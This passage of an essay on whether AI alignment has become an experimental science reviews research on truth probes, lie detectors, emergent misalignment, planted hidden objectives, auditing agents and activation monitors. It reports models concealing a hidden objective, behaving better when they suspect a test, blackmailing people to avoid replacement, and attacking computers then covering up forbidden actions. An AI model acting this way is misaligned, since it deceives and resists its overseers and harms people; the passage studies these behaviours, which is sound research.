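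Real datasets don't have the word "banana" inserted at random, so the researchers also ran more natural tests. In one, they told the model whether a character named Alice thought each review was positive or negative, and the probes picked up Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In another, Alice gave the correct topic of each text unless it was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies, while staying fairly accurate on other topics. PCA did better on this test. Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the correct answers could still be recovered from the model.

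Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may not have been tracking Alice's beliefs. In the film-review test, a probe could have succeeded by detecting whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. Such a probe would still have failed to find the truth, though in a less interesting way.

They also found that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, improved when the prompt told the model to take each question literally. They think this instruction shouldn't matter if a probe detects knowledge. Burns could answer that the instruction may have encouraged the model to actively evaluate whether a text is true, which his paper says CCS needs in order to work. But then a user would need to know which prompts make a model do this.

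The two sides disagree most about how many truth-like features there are. Burns expected only a few. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs could be consistent. Farquhar's team had hoped to build a deception detector with CCS, but became more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help with alignment, and about 70% confident that other consistency-based methods would not either.

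In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already argued that such methods were unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs. According to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they tested CCS and an earlier method on LLaMA 30B, and both failed to generalise in very basic ways. The earlier method trained its probe with labels, so adding labels doesn't solve the whole problem.

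CCS may also have depended indirectly on knowing the correct answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that every dataset in the original experiments had a balanced mix of correct answers. If "Yes" were always correct, subtracting the average of the "Yes" versions could remove the signal for truth along with the effect of the word itself. Researchers can balance a dataset only if they already know the answers.

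### From reading activations to training models

Burns and Roger later worked together on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a different approach called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). ICM has a model label a whole dataset and then trains it on its own labels. It scores a set of labels by how easily the model can predict each label from all the others and by how few contradictions the set contains. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that best fits the rest and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that improve the score and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck.

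ICM did much better than CCS. On TruthfulQA, ICM reached 90.9%, compared with 63.0% for CCS and 92.0% for training on the correct labels. On checking solutions to maths problems, the figures were 77.0%, 67.0% and 78.1%. The comparison slightly favours ICM, because ICM retrains the model while CCS only adds a small probe.

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, a task people are bad at. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while ICM was right about 80% of the time, as good as training on the correct labels. This task is closer to the problem Guzey cared about than anything in the 2022 paper. The researchers could check the answers only because the bloggers had reported their own gender.

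They then used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, though it was worse at maths and coding.

It is less clear that ICM solves the problem in the table above. A model could easily predict labels based on digits, so the method still relies on truth being the more natural pattern. When Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a less natural pattern, an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance at finding it. They also say that people must still check whether the model has understood the task as intended.

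*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. Coherent answers are those that a pretrained model can describe most briefly. Since the model has learned from the largest available sample of text, coherence measured this way is the best practical guide to what is right when labels are scarce. The argument is reasonable for ordinary questions, but on questions where the text is systematically wrong, a model's answers could presumably be both coherent and wrong.

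*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which Roger also co-authored, tested CCS and several newer methods under harder conditions. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. CCS also did significantly worse when its training examples were all correct but, oddly, not when they were all incorrect.

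The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about maths. This is a problem for Burns's plan, which used confidence to tell a model's beliefs from human opinion. In place of ICM, Canavan and colleagues ran a method that takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy, so their results don't establish how well ICM would do. An earlier fix for CCS, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), did not change their conclusions.

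### Testing for lies

In 2022, Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving set out to build one. They made 13 models that say the opposite of what they believe, and verified those beliefs using the models' written reasoning. They also told 31 ordinary models, with up to a trillion parameters, to lie.

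Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors, two of which were probes. When models were told to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with 82% balanced accuracy, and it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

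The problem with Alice also remains. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to detect the falsehoods reliably, especially when the probes had to distinguish between right and wrong answers by the same character.

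### Finding beliefs and studying them

The 2022 paper did not show what a language model believes. People had supplied the answers in all of its datasets, so a probe for what a person would say could have scored just as well as a probe for the model's own beliefs. Even perfect scores would not have distinguished the two. Later work gave more reasons for doubt.

The claim that the paper made the question open to experiment is easier to defend. Christiano and others had already posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but as a theoretical one about the worst case. Burns and colleagues worked on it with existing models and published a method specific enough for other people to test and find fault with. Within a year, researchers had compared it with random probes, replaced its loss with a standard technique, and made it fail by adding the word "banana" to its inputs.

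These experiments still need questions with known answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail unnoticed on questions that nobody can answer. Guzey's claim that the paper had shown "unsupervised alignment" to be possible depends on the method working on those questions. His broader claim that the field was becoming real requires only that researchers had a question about AI beliefs that they could get wrong and then correct.

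## Has alignment become an experimental science?

A single testable experiment like that of Burns and colleagues isn't enough to make a field a science. Researchers also have to agree on how to measure what they study so that they can compare results. Others must be able to repeat an experiment and get the same outcome. And theories have to make predictions that experiments could prove wrong.

Researchers can also fool themselves with standard methods. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity in the fish that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the many statistical comparisons it made. Méloux and colleagues think interpretability, the study of what happens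 inside neural networks, has the same problem, since several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, much as Roger did when he compared CCS with random probes.

### Guzey's answer in October 2023

Six months after the alchemy essay, and shortly after losing interest in working on alignment, Guzey wrote *Is AI alignment on track?* (2023). He complained that alignment researchers could talk for an hour about how aligned GPT-4 was without giving a number. Benchmarks existed for what AI could do and for ordinary kinds of safety, but not for alignment. When physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they calculated whether it could. But Guzey saw no rigorous model behind people's estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, which ranged from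 0.1% to 99.9%.

He then argues that things are going well anyway. He compares ChatGPT with the "paper-clipper", Yudkowsky's imagined AI that destroys humanity to make as many paper clips as possible. The paper-clipper pursues its goal ruthlessly, never stops, and misunderstands what people want, whereas ChatGPT only play-acts at having goals, stops to ask for directions, and understands people well enough that they ask it to improve their prompts. Guzey also lists five recent results, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from an AI instead of from people, and an experiment in which GPT-4 explained parts of the older GPT-2. He takes these two as signs that better models will help with alignment research, and concludes that alignment is much more tractable than people used to think.

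The complaint about missing numbers repeats one from the April essay, but the optimism is hard to reconcile with that essay. In April Guzey said that RLHF would not be enough for AGI, but in October he observed that it was working better as models got smarter. That is encouraging, but it concerns models whose work people could still evaluate. The Burns paper, his main evidence in April, isn't on the list of results. Without a way to measure alignment, he can't tell from five results how much of the problem is left.

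One of Guzey's examples shows how hard it is to judge progress from headlines. As he was finishing the essay, Anthropic published a paper on superposition, the idea that networks pack several unrelated concepts into one neuron. Guzey wrote that the company seemed to have "literally solved" its biggest interpretability problem, though he also quoted a researcher who said the technique was already known. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood as they are. If this is right, the problem Guzey thought Anthropic had solved largely didn't exist.

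Guzey also asks whether alignment is the main thing holding AI back. RLHF, which made language models useful to the public, was developed by people worried about extinction. If models still can't work on their own because they aren't aligned enough, more alignment research could bring on a fast takeoff, so he wonders whether it is time to pause that research. In April he had urged readers to join the field. The two essays don't strictly contradict each other, since a field can make real progress and still be dangerous, but a newcomer would get opposite advice from them.

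### A result that other laboratories could repeat

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI made a discovery by accident when they fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on a narrow task. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that they used 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. The data did not point out the flaws.

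GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also said that AI should enslave humans and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of unrelated questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, so the new behaviour wasn't just a loss of safeguards.

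Other groups soon got the same effect. Researchers at Imperial College London produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and their models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reproduced the original result and then tested eight other subjects, from law to car maintenance, using correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each. Training on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, but training on the correct ones didn't. Rewarding wrong answers during training was also enough to cause it.

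Wang and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the model and found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour. Training on 200 harmless examples also undid the misalignment that came from insecure code. But the misalignment was weaker under more realistic conditions. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned.

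The finding is reproducible, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter grader than Betley's, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with his.

In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict the effect from the model as it was before fine-tuning. They ran the planned training prompts through it, recorded its activations and averaged them to get a centre, c. For each of 822 test questions they computed

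distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

where h stands for the activations on that question and cos is the cosine of the angle between h and c. The distance is 0 when the two point the same way and grows as they diverge. Li and colleagues expected questions close to the training data to draw the worst answers after fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models and had GPT-5.4 rate each answer from 0 to 100 for evilness. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07.

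This prediction could have failed, which makes it more impressive than another demonstration. But the result is weaker than the figure suggests. The correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out a lot of noise. The researchers reported the correlation for the layer of each network where it was strongest, although they found it in many layers. The method also predicts only which questions will go wrong, not whether a new set of training data will cause trouble.

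Li and colleagues also dispute earlier explanations. When they rewrote training examples in a different format, such as by turning medical advice into code with the same content, the effect fell by 52.5% on average. Some researchers had proposed that all misaligned models share one direction in their activations. Li and colleagues took that direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model more misaligned. They reject the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil persona. However, they didn't rerun OpenAI's analysis of GPT-4o, so the toxic persona may still partly explain that model's behavior. Both groups have made claims that the other could check.

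### Flaws planted on purpose

Emergent misalignment is easy to see once someone asks the right question, but a model's hidden aims are harder to study because researchers usually have no ground truth to check their findings against. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created that ground truth by training a model to do whatever the automated raters used for RLHF wrongly preferred, and to conceal this when asked. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* (2025) describes how four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, did not.

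The game has since become a shared test. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that won it 13% of the time. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many agents. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model so that outsiders could use it.

The training data gave the original teams strong clues that real auditors may not have. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors played without that data. They used a new tool in which one copy of a model describes activations in words and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the better the description is judged to be. Auditors won 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it. This is progress, but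 the descriptions sometimes contain invented details.

A single planted flaw could be unusually easy or hard to find, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They implanted each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in two ways, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Some tools that had revealed useful evidence on their own didn't help the investigator, and one meant to make models more honest lowered its success rate to 22.3%.

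AuditBench is close to what Guzey asked for in 2023, a public test that has known answers and that methods can fail. But it measures how good auditors are, not how aligned a model is. The results depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the flaw. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It gave little advantage on models that had learned from examples and had also been given the tougher training against confessing. Results could differ again for a flaw that arises by accident.

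For ordinary models, the nearest thing to a score comes from automated audits. An AI auditor sets up a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make the model misbehave. Another AI then judges the transcript. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved*, around the start of 2026, that this measure is very imperfect but the best so far. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025.

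A model may behave better in a test because it has noticed that it is being tested. Anthropic's activation-reading tool found signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that coding audits were easy to tell from real use. The audits' realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code, but this didn't significantly change how often models cheated. Leike thinks that awareness of tests explains only a small part of the improvement. There is good evidence for this from one model, though it comes from the company that makes it. When Leike's colleagues removed training data that had made the model suspicious, it became both less suspicious and better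 behaved.

When they study current models, alignment researchers run experiments that others can repeat, and they sometimes make predictions that could turn out wrong. They are furthest behind in agreeing on how to measure their results.

### Why experiments on today's models may not be enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use Guzey's metaphor to reach the opposite conclusion. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the chapter on how AI companies approach the alignment of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is titled *An Alchemy, Not a Science*. Soares set out much of the reasoning in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He says that AI research was a science when people were trying to build a theory of how minds work, but that they failed, and engineers now train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without needing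 to understand the result.

Soares sets a high standard for a mature science of AI. Researchers would be able to write small programs by hand that do what trained networks do, and to predict strange failures. Several teams with these abilities would have competing theories of how AI will behave as it grows. Li and colleagues' prediction is a small step in this direction.

Even a theory that met this standard would not satisfy him, because people would eventually have to rely on it in a situation they could not test. He imagines making Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse power over a whole country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. In the same way, an AI in a laboratory can't really take over, so the first real test comes when it can. Soares adds that Newton's mechanics passed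 a vast number of tests but would still give wrong answers for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

Soares also thinks that understanding AI well enough to align it will make it easier to build more powerful AI, probably before it makes alignment possible. Guzey has a similar worry about bottlenecks, but he wondered about pausing alignment research, whereas Soares wants people to stop developing AI altogether.

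A commenter on Soares's post found it odd to say that AI became less scientific once there were actual thinking machines to study. They pointed out that the Wright brothers solved steering by building and testing better gliders, not by working out a theory first. The example supports experiments, but it doesn't answer the argument about Bob, because a glider can't detect a test and change its behavior.

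The better reply is that there may be no single critical test. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. He expects no new model to gain a decisive advantage, because building models costs so much and they improve so smoothly. Leike gives an example of such learning. In 2025, many models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being replaced. His colleagues made training data to address this, and such behaviour in the tests has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

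This shows that developers can correct a failure they have seen. It is less clear how much such training teaches a model about situations nobody thought to test. Garriga-Alonso's argument also depends on progress staying smooth, and Leike himself warns that AI capabilities might improve much faster as AI takes over more of the research.

### No answer key for smarter systems

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, calls most current language models pretty well aligned. He also now puts the chance that training a model to predict text would by itself produce a catastrophically misaligned system at 1–5%, down from 5–10%.

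Hubinger remains very worried because of the problem at the centre of Guzey's April essay. Once a system is smarter than its overseers, they have no reliable ground truth for deciding which faults to fix. In November 2025 he thought this had not really happened yet. The misaligned models researchers had found were also easy to detect, since they often wrote their bad intentions in their reasoning.

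On this view, the successes of 2025 provide little evidence about the hard part. A commenter on Hubinger's post disagreed, arguing that the way developers build today's AI already shows that intelligence needn't look like ruthless optimisation. That counts against the paper-clipper, as Guzey had argued two years earlier. But it doesn't help anyone evaluate work they can't understand, and a system with no bad intentions could still make mistakes that nobody catches.

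Hubinger's proposals would make alignment more experimental. He wants researchers to plant flaws in models, as Marks did, but to choose the kinds he expects to be hardest to handle, such as those that might come from training an AI to run a business for years. He also wants a "generalization science" that can predict from a model's training how it will behave where nobody can check. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from flaws they planted to flaws they can't see, but they would have practised on cases where they knew the answer.

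### How much is solved?

Expert opinion diverged in 2026. Garriga-Alonso had quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough. In January, according to Transformer, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, said that methods for overseeing smarter systems had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Leike was more optimistic than ever but still called aligning AI that exceeds human ability an unsolved problem.

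*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates that alignment is 10% to 20% done and that progress is probably too slow. It compares a chatbot-generated estimate of the effort so far, 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with 15,000 to 30,000 for making steam engines safe and about 3.5 million for the rocketry that led to the Moon landings. The comparison is a sensible way to think about scale, but the share of the work completed is a guess. Guzey could repeat his 2023 complaint about all of these figures. Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt agree on much about current models, but experiments on those models can't easily settle what happens when people no longer understand the output.

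That point may be getting closer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found its GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A year earlier, Hubinger had been comfortable partly because researchers could read that reasoning. AI systems had also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needed to find out why.

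For these reasons, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. It now focuses on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitors that read a model's activations. Lindsey says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

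Soares could take this as a retreat from the understanding he thinks necessary. But researchers can test whether a monitor catches real misbehaviour, while a complete explanation of a network is hard even to recognise. Cammarata thinks such an explanation is more achievable than it looked. Researchers still disagree about whether single neurons are meaningful, so they have not settled their basic concepts. By Guzey's own description of how fields develop, that part of alignment is still pre-paradigmatic.
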